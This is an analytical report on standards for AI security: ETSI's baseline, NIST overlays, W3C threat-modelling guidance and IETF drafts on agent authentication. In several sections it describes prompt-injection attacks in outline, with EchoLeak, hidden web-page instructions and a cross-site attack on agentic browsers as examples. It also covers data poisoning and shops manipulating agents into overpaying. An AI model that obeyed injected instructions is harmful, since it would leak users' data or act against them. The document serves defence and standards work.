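| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 | Developers, operators |
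| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users | 4 | 1 | Developers, operators |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | 2 | 2 | Developers, operators |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | 1 | 3 | Developers, operators |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 | Developers, operators |

There are 72 provisions in total, 49 with a "shall" and 23 without. The total matches the "72 trackable principles" that ETSI (2025) announced for the earlier technical specification. Design and development account for 57 of the provisions, though some of those, such as the duty to have a recovery plan, matter mostly after release.

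### What "shall" and "should" require

In ETSI documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. ETSI allows "must" only in direct citations. Since the standard is voluntary, a "shall" binds only an organisation that claims to follow it. That organisation has to satisfy every "shall" that applies to it, but can decline a "should" and still claim to conform.

Under principle 6, for instance, anyone who develops or operates an AI system has to publish a "clear and accessible" policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities. This requirement is easy to check by looking for the policy on the company's website. The policy also tells people who discover a flaw in a model's behaviour where to report it. Under principle 5, by comparison, "System Operators should ensure that a known good state can be restored." Because "should" marks a recommendation, an operator with no usable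 backup of its model could still conform.

Some requirements are less strict than the word "shall" suggests. Developers shall put "proportionate protections" around confidential training data and model weights, and shall provide security updates "where possible". Operators shall apply controls to the risks they find, but may consider cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". Two companies with the same chatbot could therefore take quite different security measures and both comply.

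### From a threat to a requirement

The standard's introduction gives data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as reasons why AI needs special attention. The table lists the provisions relevant to each. The last column lists what an assessor could reasonably ask to see. This is an inference from the example measures in ETSI's guide, which does not cover how to check conformity.

| Threat | Provision | Who is bound | Evidence |
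|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 5.2.4-2: document where public training data came from, how it was obtained and how the model uses it | Developers (shall) | A sourcing record for each dataset |
| Data poisoning | 5.2.4-2.1: include the source and the time of collection | Developers (should) | A log of web addresses and timestamps |
| Data poisoning | 5.2.1-4.1: check and clean data and inputs | Developers, operators, custodians (shall) | Results of the checks, repeated when the model is revised |
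| Indirect prompt injection | 5.1.2-6: grant only the permissions the system needs, and assess their risk | Developers, operators (shall) | A list of connected systems and permissions, with a risk assessment |
| Indirect prompt injection | 5.2.5-1: test before release as part of a security assessment | Developers (shall) | A test report that covers instructions hidden in uploaded files |
| Indirect prompt injection | 5.1.3-2: pass on threats that developers can't resolve | Developers, then operators (shall) | Notices to operators and to users |

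ETSI is unusually frank about the limits of its poisoning provisions. It expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, "if at all", so it mainly requires them to keep records rather than prevent poisoning. Suppose researchers announce that an attacker bought an expired web address in March and replaced the pictures there. A developer would need a dated log to find out whether it collected those pictures before or after March.

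But ETSI only recommends the dated log. A developer could meet the mandatory requirement by writing that its data came from a crawl of public web pages and was used in pretraining, but that record would be useless for the search. This looks like a substantive drafting mistake, because the required record isn't worth having without the optional details.

The guide gives an example of how the provisions can work together when a company has done more than the minimum. A fraud detection system shows a 20% jump in fraud signals, so the team investigates. It isolates the recent training data, finds skewed entries and goes back to an earlier version. This is possible only because the team kept dated data and a clean copy of the model.

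Indirect prompt injection is harder to trace in the standard, which names it in the introduction but never defines it or mentions it in any of the 72 provisions. The provision on threat modelling gives three examples of AI-specific attacks: data poisoning, model inversion (working out sensitive training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). These are only examples, but a company that used them as a checklist would not consider indirect prompt injection, such as the stranger's email.

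The permissions provision is the most useful one here, but EchoLeak shows its limits. Copilot had to read people's emails to do its job, so a rule limiting a system to the permissions it needs would have allowed that access. An assessor could have objected only to the combination of reading strangers' messages and being able to send data out. The guide does call for this sort of analysis, since it tells companies to consider what happens if a system uses its connections in the wrong order or for unintended purposes. It also suggests asking a security specialist what harm those connections could do.

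The duty to pass on unresolved threats may matter more than it seems. If Vassilev and colleagues are right that no defence against prompt injection gives full protection, every developer of a language model has an unresolved threat to report, and operators would have to tell their users about it. A standard warning in the terms of service would probably satisfy the "shall", since the detailed description of the risk and the recommended response are again only a "should".

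The guide drops or replaces several measures for models that anyone can download. For a small organisation that releases an open model, it marks rate limits as "not applicable" and replaces monitoring for abuse with advice to customers on how to do their own.

### From guidelines to a European Standard

The text began as guidelines for secure AI development, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023. The NCSC wrote them with CISA, its American counterpart, and 19 international partners endorsed them. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then drafted a code with 12 principles and asked for views on it between May and August 2024.

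DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of the 116 that addressed the overall plan, 80% supported it, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Only 45% of respondents thought the draft was detailed enough to improve security, while 32% did not.

The consultation changed the draft more than any later step did. DSIT added the thirteenth principle, on disposal, and replaced "data controller" with "data custodian" because the first term already has a meaning in data protection law. It removed fixed time periods from the training requirements. It also cut back the provisions on testing, partly because there was no agreed international framework for red teaming (testing a system by attacking it). Some respondents wanted rules on ethics, bias and safety, which DSIT rejected as out of scope.

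The provision on publishing cryptographic hashes of model components changed from "should" to "shall", while the one on being able to restore a known good state changed from "shall" to "should". In its response, DSIT also announced that the provision on continuous monitoring had become a "shall", but it is a "should" in DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), published the same day. Either the edit was lost or DSIT described the change backwards. The provision is still a "should" in the European Standard.

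DSIT took the Code to ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI (2025) published the technical specification, TS 104 223, in April, less than three months after the Code. The specification hardly changed the provisions, but it expanded the definition of a System Operator to include ongoing maintenance and explained how the roles relate to those in the EU's AI Act.

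They hardly changed on the way to the European Standard either, although national bodies reviewed the text from September to December 2025. The most noticeable difference is in the references. In the specification, ETSI listed 21 documents as "necessary for the application" of the text, among them NIST's attack catalogue, a Cisco framework and a beta version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. On a strict reading, a company would have needed all 21. The European Standard makes them optional reading. Its definition of End-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", a phrase left over from an earlier version.

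The requirements in the December 2025 standard are substantially the same as those British officials settled in January 2025, after a consultation in the summer of 2024. This kept the text stable for early adopters, but none of the provisions mentions AI agents. The guide's notes on permissions do, and they include a warning that an attacker can coerce an agent into acting.

### NIST's additions to its existing catalogue

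NIST agrees that AI security belongs within cybersecurity. It is adding AI to two documents that many organisations already use, rather than writing a separate baseline for AI.

One is SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls for US federal agencies and anyone else who wants to use it. An overlay selects the controls that matter for a particular kind of system and explains how to adapt them. For example, the catalogue already has a "least privilege" control, which limits users and programs to the access they need. ETSI wrote a new provision to apply this principle to AI systems, whereas an overlay can refer to the existing control and explain what it means for an agent with access to a mailbox.

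In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper proposing five overlays, which would cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers. Two of the five are about agents, which ETSI's provisions don't mention.

The other document is the Cybersecurity Framework, which describes results an organisation should achieve, such as detecting an intrusion, and leaves the methods open. A profile sets priorities among those results for a given purpose. NIST released a preliminary draft of a profile for AI in December 2025, the same month as ETSI's European Standard, and took comments until the end of January 2026. The profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and defending against attackers who use AI. ETSI's standard covers only the protection of AI systems. Neither the overlays nor the profile was finished when ETSI's standard was published.

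Compliance is easier to check under NIST's approach. A companion to SP 800-53 explains how assessors can verify each control by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing the system. ETSI plans something similar in TS 104 216, and its standard already refers to it, but Wired-Gov still described that document as in development after the standard had appeared. ETSI's text is much easier to start with, though, because a small company can read its 16 pages in an afternoon but would probably need a consultant to work through NIST's thousand controls.

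### Whether a baseline rewards paperwork

One objection is that companies will produce documents to satisfy an auditor without becoming any safer. The standard is open to this objection because several of its requirements produce a record, while the steps that would make the record useful are optional or loosely defined. Operators "shall log system and user actions", but they only "should" analyse the logs. Developers must test their systems, but using independent testers is only a recommendation. An operator may adopt a poorly documented model if the operator documents its reasons, assesses the risk and has some mitigating controls.

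An auditor can test some of the requirements without reading a policy. For example, developers must use technical controls to keep development separate from other work, and must protect any interface they offer to customers against attack.

A deeper problem is that one of ETSI's central requirements can't be tested as written. It requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are designed "to withstand adversarial AI attacks". No developer can show this for prompt injection if every known defence is partial, and ETSI accepts elsewhere that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems whatever the controls. An assessor will probably have to settle for evidence, mostly documents, that the company considered the attacks and tested for them.

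The baseline's developers have mostly answered a related complaint, that the requirements are a burden. Of the 65 organisations that answered DSIT's question about financial and other impacts, 62% expected some. DSIT accepts that there will be costs, but believes a successful attack would cost more, and adds that compliance lets a company show customers it is secure. It noted that very few respondents gave figures, and gave none itself. Scott Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee, goes further in *Polish presidency AI workshop* (2025), calling security standards "a launchpad for innovation". Neither argument shows that having the right documents makes a company harder to attack.

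When asked for more detail, DSIT kept the provisions general so as not to be prescriptive, and commissioned a separate guide to show what good practice looks like. *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* names the guide's author as John Sotiropoulos, who later warned about the "cognitive tax" of long guidance. ETSI's version is 74 pages long and works through each provision for a chatbot, a fraud detector, a large model provider and a small open-model developer. It makes the requirements much easier to understand, but it is optional, so a company that wants to do the minimum can ignore it. The standard's general wording makes it flexible, but also easy to satisfy on paper.

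ETSI's other reply is TS 104 008, a method for automated and continuing assessment of whether a system conforms. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time "are no longer sufficient" for systems that companies keep updating and retraining. The new method could catch a model that passed its test but became vulnerable after a later update. It still needs something measurable to monitor, which many of the 72 provisions don't supply. A further report, TR 104 159, is meant to apply the principles to generative AI with "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary, according to Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. Its planned subjects include deepfakes, misinformation and copyright, which go well beyond the security threats that the baseline was meant to cover.

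## The view that threat models must include harms to people

ETSI is leaving deepfakes and misinformation to a separate report. The W3C's Security Interest Group would put harms like these in the same threat model as attacks, because a specification can harm people even when it works as its designers intended. For example, if public services start to require a digital identity card that only runs on recent smartphones, people with older phones lose access to those services without any attack taking place.

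Simone Onofri, who leads security at the W3C, and Giovanni Corti, who works at the Italian research foundation FBK, make this case in the research magazine *ERCIM News*. They argue that when a specification becomes part of the foundations of digital infrastructure, its threat model should cover harm the system does to people, communities and the environment, as well as attacks on the system. They also want designers to consider people who don't use the system, including those its design may have shut out. They want this done early, while the group writing the specification can still change it.

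The email assistant from earlier sections also affects non-users, such as a friend who sends its owner a private message and never chose to have an AI system read it. ETSI's baseline addresses such people only once there is a security incident, but the W3C group's method would require designers to consider the friend before deciding what could go wrong.

### Earlier work on surveillance, privacy and rights

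The IETF had already moved some way toward this view. RFC 3552, its 2003 guide to writing Security Considerations sections, has a threat model in which the attacker controls the network but the computers at each end have not been compromised. This suits someone designing encryption but is less helpful if the threat is a company that receives data legitimately and then misuses it. RFC 6973 (2013) covers that case. Its privacy threats include "secondary use" (using someone's data for a purpose they didn't agree to) and "correlation" (combining pieces of information about one person).

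In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, the IETF published RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*. It committed the IETF to designing protocols that mitigate mass surveillance where possible. The RFC uses "attack" as a technical term for behaviour that subverts what the communicating parties intend, without their agreement, so even lawful surveillance can count.

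In RFC 8280 (2017), a research group at the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's sister organisation, went further by studying how protocols affect rights such as freedom of expression and writing questions for protocol designers. RFC 9620 updated those questions in 2024. Both documents come from the research stream and, unlike RFC 7258, don't have the consensus of the IETF. So the IETF as a whole has agreed that surveillance is an attack, but hasn't agreed on a general method for considering human rights.

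In a 2023 report that Onofri cites, the UN human rights office called on bodies that set technical standards for new digital technologies to build human rights into their work and make it easier for civil society to take part.

### The five questions in the W3C guide

The Security Interest Group published the first draft of its Threat Modeling Guide in January 2026 and a heavily revised one on 23 June. The group has endorsed the June draft, but the W3C and its members have not. The chapter on how to model threats is labelled "work in progress", and the one on writing Security Considerations is marked incomplete. In February, Onofri (2026) wrote that the security team was still testing the guide with W3C groups.

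The W3C guide has five questions, adapted from four by Adam Shostack, who wrote a standard book on threat modelling:

1. What is the group specifying?
2. Who might use it, and who else might it affect?
3. What could go wrong, and what harm would follow?
4. How does the group deal with each threat and harm, and where does it write this down?
5. Is the analysis thorough enough for the stage the specification has reached?

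To answer the first question, a group draws a diagram of the system's parts and the data that flows between them. It then marks the trust boundaries, where control passes from one party to another, because threats often appear there.

The second question is the main addition to Shostack's four. The group considers how the technology should benefit each kind of user and non-user, and how it could harm them. The guide also phrases this as "who pays the cost when something goes wrong".

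For the third question, the guide separates three kinds of threat. Security threats affect properties such as confidentiality and availability. Privacy threats affect privacy properties or people's expectations of privacy. Socio-technical threats start in the system and affect people, groups, institutions or the environment, perhaps through a design choice, a commercial incentive or the way an organisation deploys the product. The same problem can belong to all three. Vassilev and colleagues try to classify each attack correctly, but W3C groups only need the categories to help them notice problems.

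The guide's distinction between a threat and a harm is recent. W3C's draft of 17 June still used Shostack's phrase "harm is a threat with its impact", which conflates the two. The new draft separated them six days later. Exclusion from a service, for example, is a harm, and the threat is the path that leads to it, such as a login step that requires a camera. The distinction is useful because a working group can't forbid exclusion but can add a way to log in without a camera.

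A group can also start from the harm. It identifies who could suffer and how, then looks for the behaviour, incentive or assumption in the system that could cause that harm. If possible, it locates that cause on the diagram. It writes down the threat and decides on a response only after these steps.

There are four possible responses, which W3C defined in the January draft:

- Eliminate the threat, or remove the thing it endangers.
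- Reduce it with a safeguard.
- Transfer it to someone else.
- Accept it, which means doing nothing in the knowledge that it may happen.

Under the June draft, a group that transfers a threat should say who will handle it and why it is reasonable to assume they will. A group that reduces a threat should document what remains of it. The draft doesn't count declaring a threat out of scope as a response.

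### A payment worked through

The guide gives the example of a feature that lets a shopper confirm a payment in the browser and gives the bank cryptographic evidence of the approval. The shopper sees a request for $10 and confirms it. The merchant later claims that the shopper approved $100.

The people involved include the shopper, the merchant, the bank and the browser's maker. One trust boundary runs between the merchant's web page and the browser. The merchant controls the page, so a price displayed there doesn't prove what the shopper agreed to pay. The threat is that the merchant shows one amount and claims another. The harm is that the shopper loses $90, or spends weeks trying to get it back.

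W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2022) is a real specification for a very similar feature. The shopper's device signs the merchant's web address, the amount and the currency, and the bank can verify them. If a shopper approves $10 and the merchant claims $100, the merchant has a signature for only $10. The browser displays the details in its own interface, which the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, describes as consistent across all merchants and banks. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) was still a draft on its way to becoming a Recommendation.

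In the guide's terms, the signature reduces the threat and transfers part of it to the bank, which must check the signed amount. Some of the threat remains, because a shopper in a hurry may confirm $100 without reading the amount.

A conventional security review might stop there. The table continues the example with three more threats that a working group could plausibly find by asking who else is affected.

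| Kind of threat | What can go wrong | Harm | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The merchant shows $10 and claims $100 | The shopper loses $90 | Reduce: sign the amount. Transfer: the bank checks it |
| Privacy | Companies use the signed records to link a person's purchases | Strangers learn about the person's health or habits | Reduce: share only what the bank needs |
| Socio-technical | Banks treat a valid signature as proof of a free choice | A shopper whom a fraudster deceived gets no refund | Transfer: banks and regulators set refund rules |
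| Socio-technical | Shops stop accepting other ways to confirm a payment | People without a suitable device can't buy | Reduce: recommend an alternative. Accept what remains |

In the third row, the shopper has a problem partly because the cryptography worked perfectly. It gives the bank better evidence, which can hurt a customer who has been tricked.

### Turning "fairness" into something a specification can act on

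Onofri and Corti accept that words such as fairness, dignity and non-discrimination are aspirational, and that someone has to translate them into technical or governance measures. An engineer cannot test a browser feature for dignity, for example. The people who could do the translation often lack some of the necessary knowledge, because developers understand the system but may not know much about threats, and threat specialists may not know the system.

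The W3C's two self-review questionnaires are the simplest aids. One covers security and privacy, including what information a feature exposes and why. The other covers societal impact, including exclusion, power, surveillance, psychological well-being and the environment. Answering specific questions about its own specification is easier for a group than debating whether the specification is fair.

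Groups can also use checklists of threats. STRIDE is a security checklist whose letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that you did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. LINDDUN is a privacy checklist that covers linkability, identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability, disclosure of information, unawareness and non-compliance.

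The two lists treat repudiation in opposite ways. In STRIDE, it is a threat if a shopper can falsely deny having made a payment, while in LINDDUN it can be a threat if the shopper can't deny it, because a permanent, provable record may expose something private. The payment signature makes false denials harder but adds to the privacy problem. A group that used only STRIDE could easily see the signature as a pure improvement, which is probably the best argument for using both lists.

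Both are available as card games. A player draws a threat card and uses the diagram to argue that the threat applies to the system. Much of this work happens in W3C's *Threat Modeling Community Group*, which brings together experts in security, privacy and human rights but doesn't publish specifications. In August 2025, Onofri and two colleagues led a LINDDUN game about a browser feature for presenting digital identity documents to websites. According to W3C's *CCG Weekly 2025-08-19* (2025), participants discussed several threats, including someone impersonating the authority that issues the documents. STRIDE classifies this as spoofing, so a privacy game can also help people find security problems.

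Age checks at a bar show how the translation might work for non-discrimination. If a digital driving licence also reveals a customer's birthplace, staff can turn the customer away because of it. The LINDDUN card for disclosure of information would point a group to that flow of data. The group could then write the specification so that the customer's phone proves only that they are over 18. Staff could still discriminate on other grounds, but they would no longer learn the customer's birthplace from the age check.

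In October 2025, the W3C held a workshop using LEGO Serious Play, a method in which people build models to discuss a problem. Participants started with a list of harms from digital identity systems, taken from a research paper that Corti had co-written. They built models of the threats behind these harms and connected them into a landscape. One model showed officials discriminating when they vetted people, and another showed companies profiling users. Onofri and Corti report that the models helped participants from different professions agree on what an abstract harm looks like and which technical or governance assumptions make it possible. W3C (2025) also announced a session on combining the method with a new card deck for identity systems.

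The workshop is evidence that people can turn an abstract harm into a concrete path in a session like this. Onofri and Corti don't compare bricks with cards or an ordinary meeting, so the workshop can't show that bricks work better. They also don't report the number of participants, any measured results, or any change to a specification. Because the participants began with a ready-made list, the exercise can't show whether the method would uncover harms nobody had thought of.

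### Threat models for AI in the browser

The W3C's work on AI began badly, before the guide existed. In February 2025, the Security Interest Group adopted without objection a threat model by Tom Jones called "AI in the Browser". In April, Yasskin (2025), a Google engineer, asked whether the group had realised how narrow the threat model's scope might be. A discussion suggested that it covered only AI models that change in response to a user's behaviour, which he thought would make it "inapplicable to most reasonable exposure of AI to websites". Another participant complained that nobody had corrected its factual errors, and Onofri replied that he was waiting for feedback from Jones.

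In June, *Work Item* (Onofri, 2025) set out four situations the work should cover. A website can use a model through the browser, for example to help someone write. An extension can add AI to the browser itself. An agent such as OpenAI's Operator can use the browser for someone. Agents can also work across the web through their own protocols. A week later, Jones (2025) decided to rework his model after studying the small Gemini model in Google's Chrome. He now thought it mattered whether the AI ran inside or outside the browser, and noted that Microsoft's Copilot could do either. He expected this to be "extremely difficult for the user to understand, let alone control".

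A separate model for agentic browsers, which let an AI agent visit websites and act on them, followed in September. *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers* (Onofri, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to add Barcelona's public holidays to a work calendar. The agent finds the dates online, then asks to use the employee's login details to enter them. This combines untrusted web content with access to an account, so an instruction hidden on a web page could do real damage.

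Onofri analysed the agent with another card game, Elevation of ML, whose cards cover a model's inputs, outputs, training data and the model itself. His diagram shows where prompt injection, theft of the model, leaks of hidden instructions and several other threats could occur. Most of these threaten the system or its data; misinformation is the clearest exception. The talk used Shostack's original four questions, which don't include the one about who is affected. The user is the only person in the diagram, which doesn't show the owners of the websites the agent visits as people who might gain or lose anything.

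Other W3C discussions came closer to the guide's idea of harm. In May 2025, the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG) reviewed a proposal to let websites send prompts to a language model on the user's device. One reviewer observed in W3C TAG's *Prompt API* (2025) that most browser makers were choosing their own models, so the feature would spread models according to each browser's existing market share. Users might not notice anything wrong, but a few companies could gain more control over the web. The guide lists this kind of centralisation among the concerns that harms modelling can cover.

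In November, participants in a W3C meeting on agentic browsing disagreed about a more personal harm. The minutes, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), record one participant asking what would stop a website from persuading an agent with a spending limit to choose a slightly overpriced product. The agent would stay within its limit and so break no rule about permissions. The participant thought the damage could be greater than from ordinary marketing, because people have different biases and defences, whereas a trick that works on one copy of an agent may work on all of them.

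Another participant considered this "a different problem" and found an expensive sweater less frightening than a merchant who could read the user's email. That difference is a reasonable basis for choosing which problem to fix first. It is a weaker reason to leave the sweater out of the threat model, because the guide's definition of a threat has no minimum level of harm.

The broadest text is W3C's *Threat Model for the Web*, which the Security Interest Group first published on 26 May 2026. It is an informative draft for reviewers and is not expected to become a Recommendation. Its method includes asking who may be affected and what harm may result, but the draft has far more on how browsers work than on who might be harmed. Its tables list the user, remote websites, the network and the operating system as external parties but omit people who don't use the browser. The group has not yet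 answered the method's final question, which is whether the group did a good enough job.

The draft barely mentions agents, although they threaten one of its main assumptions, that websites which don't trust each other remain isolated. Browsers enforce this isolation through the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's content. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven agentic browsers, whose designs varied widely. In the least restrictive ones, a malicious website that succeeded with a prompt injection could use the agent to steal content from another site or forge the user's actions there. They demonstrated a complete attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and found that several other browsers met the preconditions for one. The guide already recommends treating each assumption as a possible source of threats, and isolation between websites would be a good assumption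 to start with.

### Whether harms are too vague or out of reach

Many engineers would object that "harm" has no natural limit. One speaker at the November meeting warned of a "trap of trying to solve all of the web's problems". A working group might spend months on inequality or misinformation and produce a list of concerns that implementers can't act on.

The guide reasonably answers the charge of vagueness by advising groups to turn abstract "areas of concern" into actionable threats, for which they can discuss a concrete response. It also advises them to choose a manageable number of threats and put the most important first. For example, "AI agents may be unfair to consumers" would be too vague. "A shop's page can persuade an agent to pay more while staying within its spending limit" describes how the system could lead to the harm, so a group could discuss what to do about it.

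But this advice could also encourage groups to drop the hardest threats. The guide states that "a threat without a response is not actionable", and some serious harms have no known response. Groups can keep such a threat in the document by accepting it. The draft is inconsistent about acceptance, because one passage tells groups to accept threats that are out of scope, while another says that a scoping decision is not a response. It seems to combine old and new text without reconciling them.

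The objection is also that a specification can't prevent many harms. The W3C can't make a bank give refunds or a shop charge fair prices. Under the guide, a group would transfer such a threat or document it as a remaining threat. For the overpriced sweater, the group could recommend spending limits, assign the rest of the threat to the companies that build agents, and record that small overcharges would still be possible.

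But those companies don't have to accept the job. Writing "agent developers will handle this" takes a working group almost no effort, and the shopper may still overpay. ETSI's requirement to pass on unresolved threats has a similar problem. Onofri and Corti argue that a public threat model at least shows where each party's responsibility is supposed to end. A regulator or customer could cite the model when asking an agent developer what it had done, though the developer could ignore the question.

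The guide's full example, a simplified threat model of the web, doesn't show how to handle such cases. It lists ten threats, including fake websites, stolen encryption keys and future quantum computers. Nine have a STRIDE label and the tenth has no label. None is clearly a socio-technical threat, so a working group that wants an example of one, with a response, will have to look elsewhere.

Considering people is still useful in practice, even when the only aim is to improve security. At the November meeting, participants discussed letting websites label sensitive content so that agents would avoid it. One pointed out that an agent helping a disabled person might have to ignore the label to complete the task. If the agent obeyed the label, that person could be unable to use the website, even though the label was meant to protect users.

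## The view that protection belongs in protocols and their defaults

A label on a web page protects people only if the agent's developer decides to obey it. Some standards writers want to leave fewer such decisions to individual developers. They expect most developers to keep a protocol's defaults, since changing them takes time and knowledge, so they want the defaults to be safe.

A default is the behaviour a specification prescribes unless someone deliberately changes it. A security default makes attacks harder, and a privacy default limits what others learn about a person. Browsers apply one of each to a user's location. A website can ask for the location only if the page arrived over an encrypted connection, which makes it much harder for a stranger on the same café wifi to alter the page and collect the answer. Even then, the browser doesn't share the location until the user agrees.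 Both rules apply even if the website's developer has never thought about them.

There is some evidence that developers take the easiest route. Many online services accept an API key, a fixed string of characters that a program sends with each request, and anyone who copies the key can use it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes long-lived keys as often the fastest way to get an agent working. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), which one of the foundation's community groups wrote, reports that companies give their identity teams days rather than months to connect an agent, so the teams fall back on keys. It adds that most providers of language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required API keys for direct access in March 2026. A developer who followed these providers' instructions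 would therefore have used the less secure option.

These observations come from people who work on identity standards, and neither document measures how common the problem is. But NIST drew its list of bad habits partly from public comments, so the two accounts at least support each other.

### Why agents don't fit existing logins

Ordinary logins are designed for a person who signs in, does something and leaves. An agent acts with that person's authority at several services, and it may continue for hours after the person has left. The quickest way to give an agent this access is to let it use the person's own password or login session.

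The OpenID group considers this the most pressing security threat to agents. Its members report that private equity firms let AI assistants read email and documents with a partner's login, and that insurers have agents making claim decisions while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then record the agent's actions as the human's. If a confidential file goes to the wrong person, an investigator can't tell whether the partner or the agent sent it.

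Giving each agent its own account solves only part of this. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, notes in *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) that agents can be short-lived, update themselves and act for many users at once. It proposes tying an agent's identity to a signature of its current code and model, and checking it again at every critical operation. The OpenID group raises the harder case of an agent that serves a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions. OAuth, the standard most services use for sharing access, is designed for one person granting access to one application, so it doesn't specify whose permissions the agent should have.

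### One draft, step by step

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal, an Internet-Draft whose version 03 appeared in July. Its six authors work at Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They think existing and nearly finished standards already cover most of what agents need, and they propose no new protocol. Some of these companies sell identity products built on those standards, so they have a commercial reason to prefer this answer, though it may still be right.

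The draft relies on two families of standards. Workload identity gives a running program its own verifiable name. OAuth lets someone grant an application limited access to an account without sharing a password, such as when you approve an app's request to see your calendar. The agent from the previous section, which adds Barcelona's public holidays to an employee's work calendar, shows how the two would work together.

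The agent first gets exactly one identifier, which resembles a web address and is unique within the company's systems. The identifier doesn't prove who is using it, so the agent also gets a credential that ties it to a secret cryptographic key. Before issuing the credential, the company's identity system can check what software is running and where. The credential must have an expiry date and should be short-lived, and the system renews it automatically. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents.

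The software around the language model holds these credentials, and the model must never have access to them. Otherwise a prompt injection could make the model reveal them. Kasselman and colleagues clarified this rule in version 03. It is probably the most useful protection in the draft, because it works even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

Next, the employee delegates access. The agent sends the employee to the company's authorization server, which grants access rights. The employee logs in there, preferably with a passkey, so the agent never receives the password. After the employee approves access to the calendar, the server gives the agent a one-time code. The agent proves its own identity and exchanges the code for an access token, which it presents to the calendar service. The token identifies the agent and the employee separately and lists the access it allows.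 The calendar service must consider both identities when deciding whether to allow a request.

The calendar service may consist of several smaller programs. If they passed the access token around, someone who found it in a log file could use it for another purpose. To prevent this, the service can exchange the access token for a transaction token, which is valid only briefly and for a single operation with fixed details. For example, someone who stole the transaction token for a payment couldn't reuse it with a larger amount.

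When a request needs an employee's approval, the authorization server can send a notification to the employee's phone and wait for an answer. Clicking "allow" in the agent's own window isn't enough by itself, because the server has to turn the approval into a formal grant. This prevents an agent from treating a click in its own dialog box as permission.

Finally, the company must keep logs that reveal any tampering. Each entry records the agent, the person it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time and a reference number. It also includes any risk assessment behind the decision, and any later withdrawal of access and the reason for it. An investigator could see that the agent changed the calendar and that the employee had authorised it. If the company withdraws access, services must stop accepting the old tokens without undue delay.

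### Where the draft stops

Something has to turn the employee's request for holidays in a calendar into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues call the request a "mission" and expect the agent to work out the permissions in a planning step, but they leave the method out of scope. This is a serious omission if defaults are supposed to provide protection. If the agent's plan includes access to the whole mailbox just in case, the agent will get that access unless the server or the user refuses.

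The draft also doesn't set a maximum lifetime for credentials. The OpenID group found tokens in real use that lasted four months, and it wants most agent tokens to expire within minutes. A four-month credential with an expiry date would go against a recommendation in the draft ("should") but would not violate any of its requirements ("must").

The draft's Security Considerations section has two short paragraphs, which mostly refer readers to the documents the draft builds on. Those documents cover stolen tokens and fake login pages well, but most of them predate agents. Prompt injection appears in the draft only as the reason for keeping credentials away from the model.

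### Drafts that want rules made for agents

The draft *Security Requirements for AI Agents* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an agent's whole life cycle. Three of the five authors work at Huawei, and the other affiliation listed is CESI, a Chinese standards institute. In version 02, from October, a new kind of authority issues credentials to agents, and a registry lists the agents so that others can find them. An agent asking for a credential might have to supply an inventory of its models and datasets, an endorsement from its provider and proof of whom it acts for. A "master agent" receives requests from outside, checks permissions and distributes the work.

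Like Kasselman and colleagues, Ni and colleagues recommend reusing the IETF's work on workload identity, but they leave open whether companies can reuse their present ways of granting access or whether agents "require a new authorization model completely". They are also less strict than Kasselman and colleagues about credentials, listing API keys and passwords among the ways an outside agent might prove its identity, although they too want to keep secrets away from agents.

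The master agent looks like the riskiest part of the design because it reads job requests from strangers and also manages credentials and security policy. If a language model runs it, an attacker needs to mislead only that agent to reach everything behind it. A firewall sits in front of it, but one that checks network traffic is unlikely to recognise a misleading request.

Another draft, *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026), comes from Nokia and China Mobile. It argues that agents differ from traditional software because they choose their tools and partners while running. When one agent passes work to another, the second must not receive more rights than the first had, and every agent in the chain must be able to tell who originally authorised the task.

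Reddy and colleagues also propose a checkpoint for long tasks. The agent pauses, explains what it wants to do and what might follow, and waits for a yes, a no, or a yes with changes. If nobody answers in time, the agent halts that part of the task, so the default is safe. Kasselman and colleagues admit that the approval protocol they recommend doesn't suit confirmations in the middle of a task, and the checkpoint addresses that gap. But if company policy allows, the agent that assigned the work can answer the checkpoint itself, so a checkpoint doesn't guarantee that a person reviewed the request.

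None of the three drafts carries IETF consensus, and no working group has adopted any of them. Each has "Network Working Group" at the top, but this is a standard heading and doesn't name a group that agreed to the text. The draft by Ni and colleagues has a placeholder where a working group's mailing list address should be. The May draft by Reddy and colleagues was due to expire on 23 November 2026. They wrote it to guide work on a suite of agent protocols that they describe as "being developed at the IETF".

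The components that Kasselman and colleagues build on have more support. OAuth 2.0 has been an RFC since 2012. The newer components, such as transaction tokens and the format for agent names, have the "draft-ietf-" prefix, which means the working groups on OAuth and workload identity have adopted them. Those groups cover far more than agents, and the newer components were still unfinished in July.

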